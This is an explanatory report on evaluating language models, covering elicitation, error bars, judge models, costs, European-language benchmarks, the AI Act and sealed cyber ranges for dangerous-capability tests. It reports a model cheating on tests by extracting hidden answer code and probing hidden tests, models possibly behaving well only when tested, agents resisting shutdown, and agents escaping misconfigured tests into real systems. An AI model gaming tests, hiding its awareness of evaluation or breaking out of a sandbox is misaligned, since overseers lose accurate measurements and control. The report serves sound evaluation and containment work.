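A model's first score often understates its ability. *Elicitation* means drawing out more of that ability by rewording instructions, adding tools, allowing more reasoning or, in some evaluations, training the model further. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where weak elicitation can make an unsafe model look safe.

Evaluators adjust the set-up, check the score and adjust again, which can inflate the score just as picking the best of twenty saved versions of a model can. The Network calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the end.

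For the Riga team's 500 questions, that leaves about 120 for the final score. The margin of error for a model that scores around 70 per cent grows from four points to eight. The Network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tuning items matters more than their share of the total. With 500 questions, a team might reasonably tune on 100 and keep 400 for the final score.

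The number of attempts also changes the result. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of finding a way into a computer on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

Both 20 and 89 per cent correctly describe the model. The first figure is relevant to a clerk who needs a correct summary on the first attempt, and the second to an attacker who can try many times without being noticed. A report that gives either figure without the number of attempts is nearly useless.

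Poor elicitation can be seen in the logs when the model refuses a harmless task, sends commands in a format that the tool doesn't accept, or runs out of tokens in the middle of a promising attempt. If a small change to the instructions raises the score by fifteen points, further changes would probably raise it more. Tuning has gone too far if the model scores lower on the final items than on the tuning items.

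For this work, experienced staff matter more than chips. Someone who has worked on getting the best performance out of ten models will recognise a formatting problem in minutes, while a newcomer may report it as a limit of the model. Shared staff could also put equal effort into each model in a comparison, whereas a developer testing its own model against a rival's has little reason to do so.

### Running the test more than once

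Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called *temperature*, but small differences remain, for example because a hosting company processes many users' requests together.

Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. Its average score is two thirds. At temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, which is correct on three quarters of the questions, so the measured score rises although the model itself is unchanged. Miller advises evaluators not to change the temperature unless they want to study the model at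 the new setting.

The better method is to ask each question several times and average the results, though the gain soon tails off. For questions whose difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller shows that $K$ answers per question leave a fraction

$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

of the variance that a single answer would give. Two answers remove a third of it and four remove half. No number removes more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the evaluator happened to choose.

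METR launches six runs for each task, about 1,000 in all. It measured a horizon of roughly two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Extra runs therefore add information only about the mixed third.

METR's whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs take only about a day in theory, because machines crash and tasks need repairs. A facility with staff on call and spare machines could shorten this, but it would need to record which runs it restarted, because restarting only the failures will raise the score, even if the evaluator doesn't intend it.

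### Scoring by rule, by person and by model

Grading by rules is cheap and consistent, but SWE-bench Verified shows that a strict rule can reject good work. People can judge open-ended answers such as summaries, but they cost more and often disagree. Many evaluators now use a second language model, called a *judge*, to grade answers against written criteria.

The judge makes mistakes of its own, which an evaluator can measure by having people grade a sample. Suppose that the judge passes 95 per cent of the good summaries and 20 per cent of the bad ones. A model that writes good summaries 40 per cent of the time will then get a score of

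$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.50.$$

Knowing the two error rates, the evaluator can work backwards from a score $q$ to the true rate,

$$p = \frac{q - 0.20}{0.95 - 0.20},$$

which returns 40 per cent for a score of 50. The correction depends on the sample of human grades, so uncertainty about the judge's error rates widens the margin on the final score. A facility could keep a pool of trained graders for this, including people who can tell a good official summary in Estonian from a bad one.

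A model sometimes earns points without doing the task. METR uses "cheating" for exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same kind of harness (METR 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it put programs into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

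The resulting time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged the model's ability partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend. Elsewhere, METR advises treating flagged runs carefully, which takes staff time. Software and staff first search the logs for suspicious passages, and then several people must read the flagged runs. The Network suggests cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it, which also stops models from looking up benchmark answers.

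A model may also behave differently because something in the task suggests that it is being tested. This matters most for safety questions, since a model that behaves well only when tested would pass. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the Network asks them to report any they find. However, a model can react to a test without writing anything about it, and researchers have no settled way to measure that.

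METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, but warned that a sudden improvement in later models might mean only that they had learned to avoid detection. An evaluator can run the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic names, dates and files, and compare the results. If the results differ, the realistic version is the better guide to real use, but if they match, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

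### Computing the margin of error

Take a model that answers 70 per cent of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are independent samples of the kind of work in the claim, the standard error, a measure of how far the score would typically stray from the true rate by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205.$$

The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about four points either way. Halving it to two points would take 2,000 questions.

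Comparing two models takes many more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of three points, while accepting a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap where none exists, each model needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}700$$

questions. That calculation treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. When both answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question, and the variation in difficulty partly cancels out. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,800 questions are enough. Miller gets down to 969 in an example where the evaluator reads the probability of each right answer directly, which removes the randomness of the answers.

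Related questions push the margin the other way. Suppose the 500 questions are really 50 letters, each reworded ten times, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of questions is then

$$\frac{500}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 91,$$

and the margin grows from four points to about nine. Miller measured this effect with real models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. On a mathematics test that consists of the same problems in several languages it was nearly twice as large, which anyone planning a test in 24 official EU languages should bear in mind.

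Many published margins of error ignore these effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60 per cent too small. A published margin of four points would then be about seven to ten points.

Software can do the arithmetic. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for error bars and comparisons, and Inspect includes the basic calculation. NIST's guidance document AI 800-3 presents a more advanced statistical model. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The evaluator still has to specify which questions belong together. A facility's statistician would help most before the test, for example by telling a team that its 200 questions are too few to settle the comparison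 it wants to make.

### What an evaluation costs

An agent evaluation with 100 tasks, ten runs of each and two million tokens a run uses two billion tokens. In July 2026 the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol was $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $30 per million that it writes, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*. Agents mostly read, because each step sends the record of the earlier steps back to the model. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reading, the bill is

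$$1{,}800 \times \$5 + 200 \times \$30 = \$15{,}000.$$

Discounts for repeated text could lower this cost considerably. Staff usually cost more, as do human baselines, which are the times or scores of people who attempt the same tasks. The other figures below are illustrative and based on rates of $75 an hour for staff and $100 an hour for skilled test-takers.

| Part of the evaluation | Assumption | Cost |
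|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 2 billion tokens, nine-tenths of them read | $15,000 |
| Setting up, eliciting and running | Two people for two weeks | $12,000 |
| Reviewing suspicious runs | 100 runs, two reviewers, half an hour each | $7,500 |
| Human baselines | 100 tasks, three people each, four hours a task | $120,000 |

The first evaluation costs about $155,000 and the next one about $35,000, because the evaluator can reuse the times it measured for humans on the tasks until the tasks leak or become too easy. This reuse is the strongest economic argument for a shared facility, because ten teams that each paid for their own baselines would spend $1.2 million on the same information.

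For the same number of runs, adding tasks reduces the margin of error more than repeating them. With 100 tasks whose difficulty varies evenly, one run of each gives a margin of about ten points, and ten runs of each reduce it to about six. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would reduce it to about three, but someone would have to write 900 more tasks and time people on them. Cutting the runs per task from ten to four raises the margin only to about seven points and saves $9,000 in fees. EuroHPC's grants of machine time cover neither these fees nor the human baselines.

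### Reporting so that others can repeat the run

A useful report gives the score with its margin of error, the number of questions and groups, and the number of attempts. It also describes the elicitation, including settings the evaluators tried and dropped, and any cheating or signs that the model recognised the test. The Code of Practice, which makers of general-purpose models can follow voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act, requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

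To repeat a run on another machine, a second team needs the exact versions of the model, harness and tasks, the name of whoever hosted the model, the full wording of the instructions, every setting, and the scoring rules or the judge's criteria. A *container*, a file that packs a program together with the other software it needs, saves the team from rebuilding this setup by hand. The Network recommends keeping the complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, with labels that separate trial runs from the final one. With closed models, the team may still be unable to repeat the run, because the supplier can change or withdraw a version at any time.

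A hidden test no longer works once it is published in full. A facility could instead publish the method and a few sample questions, keep the rest private, and let a second evaluator repeat the run on the facility's systems.

Even a faithful copy will not produce the same text word for word, since chips round numbers slightly differently and models pick tokens at random. The two scores should still agree within the margin for a question-by-question comparison. If the Riga model gets 78 per cent on Leonardo's Nvidia chips and 70 per cent on LUMI's AMD chips, with the same questions and settings, rounding is unlikely to explain the gap. The team should look for a missing marker or a shortened text before it reports either figure.

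## Test sets for European languages and legal requirements

The Riga team wrote 500 questions for its own use. A shared set of Latvian questions would have saved it work and let buyers compare its model with others. Such a set is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so a company that paid for a Maltese test would help its rivals as much as itself. This is a good reason for public bodies to pay instead. They would also have to pay for replacements, since a public set loses its value once models have trained on it.

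### Building a test in a smaller language

The cheapest way to make a test set in another language is to run an English one through translation software. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) describes the main European example, *EU20*, which consists of five well-known tests translated into 20 languages with DeepL. The best known of the five is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. The others are ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic problems), HellaSwag (choosing how a short passage continues) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

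Two years later, some of the same researchers audited the translations in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026). They found that 327 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language, probably because DeepL handled sentence fragments poorly. They also had three language models look for translation errors and counted those that at least two reported. By this measure, 73 per cent of ARC items were free of errors, compared with 66 per cent for MMLU and 19 per cent for HellaSwag. Latvian, Estonian and Greek scored lowest on a separate automatic measure of quality. The researchers have released a corrected edition.

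The audit's error rates are rough estimates. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic error detectors with professional translators in nine languages. Versions of the three models used in the audit scored between 0.13 and 0.23 for agreement with the translators, where 1 is perfect agreement. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.55. The measure is strict, since a model gets no credit for finding the right mistake if it marks the wrong words. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that HellaSwag translates worse than ARC than of the number of errors in either.

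Some of the errors change the question completely. In French, "wrong" became "faux", which turned a question about morality into one about fact. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet became metres and the calculation no longer worked. The researchers tested eight models and allowed for whether each could answer the English original. A translation error went with a drop of about 6 to 8 points in the chance of a right answer. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63 per cent of the translated items, so the overall loss is about

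$$0.63 \times 6.76 \approx 4.3$$

points. The ranking of the models barely changed. A housing office that only wants the better of two models thus loses little by using a flawed translation. If it insists on 85 per cent accuracy, though, it could reject a model that deserves to pass.

People can translate the test instead. The Commission's translation department, DG Translation, released EU MMLU in 2026. According to Slator (2026), a news site for the language industry, professional translators and master's students translated the questions without starting from a machine version, and revised one another's work. The first release has over 1,000 questions and lists 16 official languages, with the rest to follow. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes the students' part, which covered 11 languages and also trained them in revision and project management. Human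 translation improves the quality of the questions, but because there are far fewer of them than the roughly 14,000 test questions in the original MMLU, the margin of error is about three points instead of less than one.

Even a well-translated test keeps the subject matter of the original. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 28 per cent of MMLU's questions require knowledge of a particular culture, and that the test leans towards Western concepts. The paper also lists tests that Europeans built from local material. A Polish one has 600 manually written questions on subjects from history to grammar, and the Italian test ITALIC takes 10,000 questions from the exams of public institutions. If a model scores 70 on a Polish test and 80 on an Italian one, however, the scores alone don't show whether the model is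 weaker in Polish or the Polish test is harder.

Some test developers now use a language model to write the questions. MultiWikiQA, for example, consists of questions that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests. This method provides tests for small languages at low cost, but Gemini's mistakes can end up in the answer key, and most models were probably trained on the same Wikipedia articles.

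The costs below are illustrative and cover 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 50 words each in one language. They are based on rates of €0.10 a word for translation, €0.05 a word for correction or revision, and €50 an hour for other skilled work. They allow an hour to write and check each new question and five minutes to convert each old exam question.

| Method | Cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
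| Machine translation | Under €10 | Errors lower the scores, and the content stays foreign |
| Machine translation with human correction | €2,500 | Fewer errors, same foreign content |
| Human translation and revision | €7,500 | Same foreign content |
| Reusing official exams | About €4,000 | Models may have seen the questions, and school subjects dominate |
| New questions by native speakers | €50,000 | Scores are not comparable between languages |

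### When a translated test is good enough

The price gap makes it useful to know when a translated test is good enough. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 open models on translated MMLU and on native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They first compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

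Strong models do well on most tests, so similar rankings prove little by themselves. The researchers therefore fitted the equation

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 b + \beta_3 x$$

to the scores, where $y$ is a model's score on the native test, $s$ is the logarithm of its number of parameters, $b$ is its score on a reading test in the same language, and $x$ is its score on translated MMLU. They fitted the equation with and without the last term. The difference shows how much of the variation in native scores the translated test explains beyond the model's size and its grasp of the language.

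| Native test | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4% | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1% | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.9% | Marginal |
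| Estonian exam questions from a smaller set | 0.72 | 5.9% | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5% | None |

"Robust" means that the effect held when the researchers resampled the models and when they left out any one family of models. The figure for the Estonian school exams is low because model size and reading ability already explained 95.4 per cent of the variation. The translated test accounted for about half of the rest.

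On facts about Sweden, the two tests rank roughly a quarter of model pairs in opposite order. Local content is the obvious explanation, but this was also the only test in which models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, and the study design can't separate the two effects. The Norwegian quiz, which is full of Norwegian culture, showed much less disagreement.

The models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and almost any test can separate the largest from the smallest, so a buyer choosing between two models of similar size should expect less agreement than the table shows. For the Riga team, translated MMLU is a reasonable first filter for choosing a model to build on, but it can't show whether the model knows which Latvian office handles housing appeals.

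### Which languages have tests

IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Developers have made versions of it in all 24 official EU languages, and *EuroAlpaca* (2026) records how they made each one.

| How the version came about | Official EU languages |
|---|---|
| English original | English |
| Native speakers or professional translators | Danish, Estonian, Finnish, German, Greek, Spanish, Swedish |
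| Localised and checked translation | Czech, Dutch, French, Hungarian, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian |
| Machine translation with localisation only | Bulgarian, Croatian, Irish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Slovak, Slovenian |

By this count eight languages are poorly covered, but the number depends on which tests are included. Lithuanian, for example, has native exam questions, and Slovenian has SloBENCH, a national collection that includes carefully localised tests. Croatian, Irish and Maltese are in a weaker position because they are also the three official EU languages missing from EU20, as OpenGPT-X's *European LLM Leaderboard* notes.

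A test set can include a language with very few examples, or with examples that no native speaker has checked. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) describes a test of longer conversations in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. Native speakers checked six of the 30, of which only German, Greek and Hungarian are official EU languages. They found little to correct, but nobody made the same check in Irish. EuroBench, a one-person project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has a Maltese set of ten examples that tests whether one sentence follows from another. A model that got seven of them right could have a true accuracy from about 40 to 90 per cent.

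EuroEval is the broadest of the running leaderboards that mix native and translated tests. It grew out of ScandEval, a project for the Scandinavian languages at Denmark's Alexandra Institute. Early in 2026 it covered 18 European languages, including Icelandic, which is not an official EU language, so at least seven of the EU's 24 official languages were missing. Its Portuguese section began with three human-made sets and four machine-translated ones, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of euroeval*. The blogger duarteocarmo says in *A Benchmark for language models on European Portuguese* that a small group put the collection together over a couple of weeks. If a few people can add a language that quickly once the data exist, a lack of data is the main obstacle to covering more languages. Users still need to look at the individual sets, because a single rank doesn't distinguish the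 native ones from the translated ones.

Developers' own results need the same care. The EuroLLM team, which builds open models for European languages, published a 22-billion-parameter version in February 2026. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports average scores over the 24 official languages and ranks the model first among the fully open European models it was compared with, but behind the best models whose makers publish only the parameters. An average can hide poor results in a few languages. For example, a model that scored 75 in 21 languages and 45 in Croatian, Irish and Maltese would average about 71. The paper's appendix gives the results for each language, so a buyer who needs Maltese can check that score separately.

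DG Translation also has its own model, the EU Institutional LLM, which it built from the French company Mistral's Mixtral and the EU's archive of official translations. Slator reports that it beat the original Mixtral in every language tested, on a benchmark made from EU institutional texts. The benchmark suits a model meant for officials, but it closely resembles the training material, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle other writing, such as a tenant's letter of complaint.

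OpenEuroLLM, whose training runs are described in the section on supercomputers, is also building evaluation tools. *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports work on software that runs the same evaluation on different European supercomputers. The project has also released small reference models for various languages, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Because the models are built alike, an odd score in one language can point to a fault in the test or in the training data. OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* lists an open-source evaluation package due on 31 July 2026. The project's coordinator, Jan Hajič, gives benchmarks "in native form" for all languages as a longer-term goal, meaning tests that people have translated or inspected, including their content. This is a looser standard than questions written from scratch.

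Public money also supports languages outside the EU's 24 official ones. The €40 million project LLMs4EU includes a leaderboard for Luxembourgish, which the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology launched in April 2025 (LIST, 2025). These projects have no common plan. The Commission held an expert workshop on a common approach in December 2024, and Vintar and colleagues have since proposed a European registry that would record how each test was made and show where tests are lacking.

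### Turning the AI Act into scores

Buyers and officials may also want to test whether a model complies with the law, but the AI Act states its requirements in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without specifying how to measure them.

COMPL-AI was an early attempt to supply the measurements for language models. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published it in October 2024. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the Act's rules into technical requirements, chooses existing benchmarks for each, and runs them on 12 popular models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks, arranged under the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI.

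Robustness shows how the chain works:

1. The principle is technical robustness and safety.
2. In the Act, Article 15 asks for systems that cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies.
3. As a technical requirement, this becomes a demand that the model respond correctly when its input changes slightly.
4. One of the benchmarks is the BoolQ Contrast Set. BoolQ gives the model a passage and a yes-or-no question. In the contrast set, experts have made small edits that often reverse the right answer.

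An equivalent for official letters would ask whether a tenant has 30 days to reply, and then whether the tenant has 20 days. A model that relies on the general form of the question will answer yes both times.

If a model gets 90 per cent of the original questions right but only 75 per cent of the edited ones, the drop shows that it often misses details in the text. The scores are much less useful for judging whether a system meets the Act's requirement, because the questions are in English and concern Wikipedia passages, while the requirement applies to a finished system in a particular use. The Act also sets no pass mark. An accuracy of 75 per cent might be acceptable in a tool whose summaries a clerk checks, but not in one that decides who gets housing support.

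*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* reports that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act's requirements. This is better read as a list of weaknesses than as a finding that anyone broke the law, because there are no pass marks and the Act's requirements for models and high-risk systems did not yet apply in 2024.

COMPL-AI's benchmark table has no technical requirement under human agency, the principle that people should stay in control. Some duties depend on information that only the provider has, and the researchers accept that providers might show better compliance if they disclosed it to regulators. They also found serious shortcomings in the benchmarks and called for more depth on individual requirements.

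COMPL-AI has no legal force. The later Code of Practice leaves the choice of suitable evaluations to providers of the largest models instead of prescribing benchmarks. For high-risk systems, technical standards are meant to specify the test methods. COMPL-AI is still useful to a start-up that wants early warning of problems, as long as it doesn't show customers the score as proof of compliance.

### The case against benchmarks, and the builders' answers

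The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a broader critique, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, in February 2025. It reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and is addressed to policymakers and auditors as well as developers. Some of the faults it lists arise when people build a test, such as biased data, poor documentation and contamination. Others concern what the test measures, since a benchmark labelled as a test of reasoning may reward something else, and a single round of text questions is a poor guide to a system that people use over many exchanges. The review also cites incentives as a problem, because companies gain from high scores and can tune their models to get them.

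The JRC's researchers looked for publications that deal mainly with the limitations of benchmarks, so their review is useful for identifying possible problems but a poor guide to how often they occur or how much they affect scores. A survey of 445 benchmarks, cited by Thellmann and colleagues in *Gold vs. Translation*, gives a better idea of how common problems are. It found widespread doubts about whether the tests measure what they claim to.

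Benchmark builders have mostly responded to this kind of criticism by changing their tests. The EU20 team corrected its data and found that the errors had changed scores by a few points but hardly affected the ranking. LiveBench, an English-language test, counters contamination with monthly updates and questions from recent sources. DG Translation has published quality criteria for tests in EU languages. These measures address faults in how tests are built but do little about incentives, because a company can still report only the benchmarks on which its model does well. A buyer can reduce that problem by choosing the tests before seeing any scores.

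Without benchmarks, a small buyer would have to rely on sales demonstrations or its own tests. A public test with known faults is usually better than either for drawing up a shortlist. The review's criticisms apply most strongly when an official treats the score as proof of safety.

### Who should keep the questions

Keeping test questions private slows contamination but also hides mistakes in them. The EU20 researchers found the empty answer options because they had the data, and outsiders could have found them too. Only those who keep a private test can check it for such faults, and they need a reason to do so.

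Companies that sell models are poorly suited to the job because they would be testing their own products. Universities write many of the best tests, but their funding usually ends with the project. AI Factories have the machines, but their staff work for the start-ups whose models they would be testing. The AI Office has reason to commission private tests, mainly to check the most capable models for serious risks, but it is unlikely to spend that money on tests of Latvian grammar.

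DG Translation is a better candidate, at least for questions that should be the same in every language. It has professional translators and has already run one such project. But it would have a conflict of interest, because it would hold the private test questions while its own model, the EU Institutional LLM, was being ranked. It could fix this by handing the questions to a separate team or by leaving its own models out of the ranking. National language institutes could write the native questions, which require knowing what a Maltese or Irish speaker would find odd.

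The cost would be modest. Suppose that the bank holds 2,000 native questions in each of the 24 languages and replaces a quarter of them every year. At the €50 a question assumed earlier, the first edition costs €2.4 million, and each year's replacements cost

$$500 \times 24 \times €50 = €600{,}000,$$

or 1.5 per cent of the LLMs4EU budget. The translated part and the staff who run the tests would add to this.

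Replacing questions makes it harder to compare one year's scores with the next. The keeper can correct for this by running the same open model on both editions. If the model gets 62 per cent on the old questions and 57 on the new ones, the new edition is about five points harder, and the keeper can allow for that in other models' scores. The model should be strong enough to score well above chance, which may rule out OpenEuroLLM's small reference models on difficult questions. Its training should also have ended before the old edition came into use. Otherwise, leaked questions could raise its score on the old edition and make the new one look harder than it is.

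The keeper could then publish each year's retired questions with their answers. Outsiders could check them for errors, though a year late, and start-ups could practise on them for free without distorting the ranking.

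## Secure environments for tests that could cause harm

Some tests could cause harm if the model succeeds. For example, a model that broke into a hospital's real network during a test could harm patients. Such tests need an environment where success does no damage, which shared supercomputing centres rarely offer.

### Where the danger comes from

The most obvious tests that could cause harm are those of a model's ability to attack computer networks. The evaluator gives the model hacking tools and tells it to break into a target. If the settings contain a wrong address, or the target has a forgotten internet connection, the model could attack someone else's system. Weaker tools would make the test safer, but the results would understate what the model can do.

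In biology tests, evaluators mostly ask the model how to troubleshoot failed laboratory experiments, and specialists grade the answers. The tests seldom involve living material, but a correct answer to the most sensitive questions could help somebody make a weapon, and so could the graders' answer key. Disconnecting the computer from the internet gives little protection if the wrong person can read the screen, so the main safeguards are vetting people and controlling documents. Evaluators can also ask about a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one, but they must then argue that skill with one carries over to the other.

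Agents can do damage even when nobody has asked for an attack. An agent with an email account and a payment card may write to real people or spend real money while doing an ordinary task. Some evaluators also want to know whether an agent would gather computing power for itself or resist a shutdown. To find out, they have to give it the chance in an environment where neither would cause harm.

### What a sealed environment consists of

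A language model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into commands, runs them on a computer and sends the results back to the model. An evaluator can therefore put the tools and targets on isolated servers with no route to the internet, and keep the harness outside to pass text between those servers and the model. This works even for a closed model, which stays on its maker's computers.

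For attack tests, the isolated servers hold a *cyber range*. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines cyber ranges as controlled environments that simulate digital systems, networks or infrastructure without affecting real ones. A range for an electricity company might contain office computers, a server for meter readings, control-room software and scripted employees who open emails. Its builders plant known flaws, so the evaluator knows which ones the model could find, and software resets the range after each run. Many ranges have no human defenders, which makes an attack easier than on a guarded network.

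Agents still need accounts and software. The facility can create accounts that work only inside the range, and keep its own copies of common software packages so that agents don't have to download them. The API key used to pay for the model should be kept with the harness, where the agent can't read it.

Logging means recording every command, reply and network connection. The log has to be stored outside the range, because an agent that controls a machine could alter the records on it. Someone with the authority to stop the test also has to watch the log during the run. A log of a successful attack is sensitive, so the facility needs rules on who may read it and when to delete it.

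Those rules depend on trusted staff. National security authorities in the Member States vet people for security clearance, which can take months, so a facility can't count on new evaluators starting sensitive work right away. Nationality can also limit access, as when the United States barred foreign nationals from certain models in 2026.

Protecting a model's parameters, also called its weights, matters when the facility holds a copy of an unpublished model. It also matters after evaluators have trained an open model further to see how dangerous it could become, because their version may be worse than the public one. One defence is to limit the speed of outgoing traffic. At one megabit per second, a thief who wanted a model of EUROPA's size, about 800 gigabytes, would need

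$$\frac{800\times10^{9}\times 8}{10^{6}} = 6.4\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 74 days, to copy it out. Test results, which are mostly text, would pass through the same connection in minutes. The limit does nothing against someone who walks out with a disk.

Each barrier can fail, and tests involve many runs. If one run in a thousand found a gap, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs would be

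$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A second, independent barrier with the same failure rate would cut that to about 0.1 per cent. In practice, barriers often fail together, for example when a technician copies one faulty settings file to every machine. In 2026, AI agents got out of misconfigured tests and into other organisations' real systems. Public facilities should therefore expect to make such mistakes and have people who did not build the environment look for its gaps before testing begins.

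### The platform that ENISA and the JRC are building

Under the Action Plan, published on 7 July 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) are to organise a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. The Commission suggests they could upgrade a platform the JRC already runs. They are also to adapt existing cyber ranges where possible and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can pledge their own ranges and may receive aggregated results in return.

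The intended users are public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy, finance and health. ENISA decides who gets access, in coordination with the JRC. Users bring their own keys to the models and their own tools, pay their own costs, and remain responsible for their testing methods. The public side provides the environment and shared rules on security and confidentiality.

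Suppose a Latvian electricity company wants to know whether a model can find and repair flaws in its systems without cutting off the power. It plans 50 scenarios with ten runs each. That is half as many runs as in the earlier $15,000 example of an agent evaluation, so the model fees would be about $7,500. The company would pay these fees and its testers' salaries. A large company can easily afford this, but a small water utility with no security team would have access to a secure environment and no staff to run the tests.

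The confidentiality rules matter because the maker of a closed model receives every prompt. If the electricity company copied its real network into the range, the model would need descriptions of that network, and these would go to a supplier that is probably American. To avoid this, the company could use an invented network of the same type or run an open model on the platform's own servers.

The results are also hard to combine if each user chooses its own methods, although the Commission wants ENISA to aggregate them. If a bank reports that model A found 70 per cent of the planted flaws and a hospital reports 50 per cent for model B, the difference could come from the range, the tools or the prompts. ENISA could ask all users to run the same ten tasks in addition to their own tasks, which would cost little and give it results it could compare.

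The platform was due in the last quarter of 2026. On 9 October, Stanciuc (2026) still reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that it was due at the end of the year. As of December it does not appear to have opened, and neither ENISA nor the JRC seems to have announced a launch.

### Why the platform will not check compliance with the AI Act

The Commission states that the platform is not meant for evaluating whether general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. It says that the platform's users want to know whether a model is suitable for a particular security task, whereas an evaluation for the Act assesses the risks the model poses and how well its provider has reduced them, which takes different skills and resources.

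The two questions can have opposite answers for the same test. Suppose a range contains ten planted flaws, and a model reports 100 suspected flaws, of which six are real. A defender who spends half an hour checking each report needs 50 hours to confirm the six, and could reasonably reject the model because it wastes too much time. A regulator could still treat the model as a serious risk, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works and loses little by trying the false ones.

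The electricity company should test the model as it will use it, including the supplier's safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, whereas a regulator needs to know what happens when a skilled user gets round those safeguards.

The compliance work will therefore go elsewhere, including to an EU evaluation capacity that the Commission plans to support from 2027. For cyber risks, the AI Office already has a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini. The consortium will develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

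ENISA's own tests already blur this line. A spokesperson said that the agency is examining how well Mistral's models identify, correct and exploit security flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). Attackers exploit flaws, so the results on exploitation would also be relevant to a regulator. The separation still has an advantage, because companies may share more with a platform that helps defenders than with one that collects evidence for fines.

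### How ENISA got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

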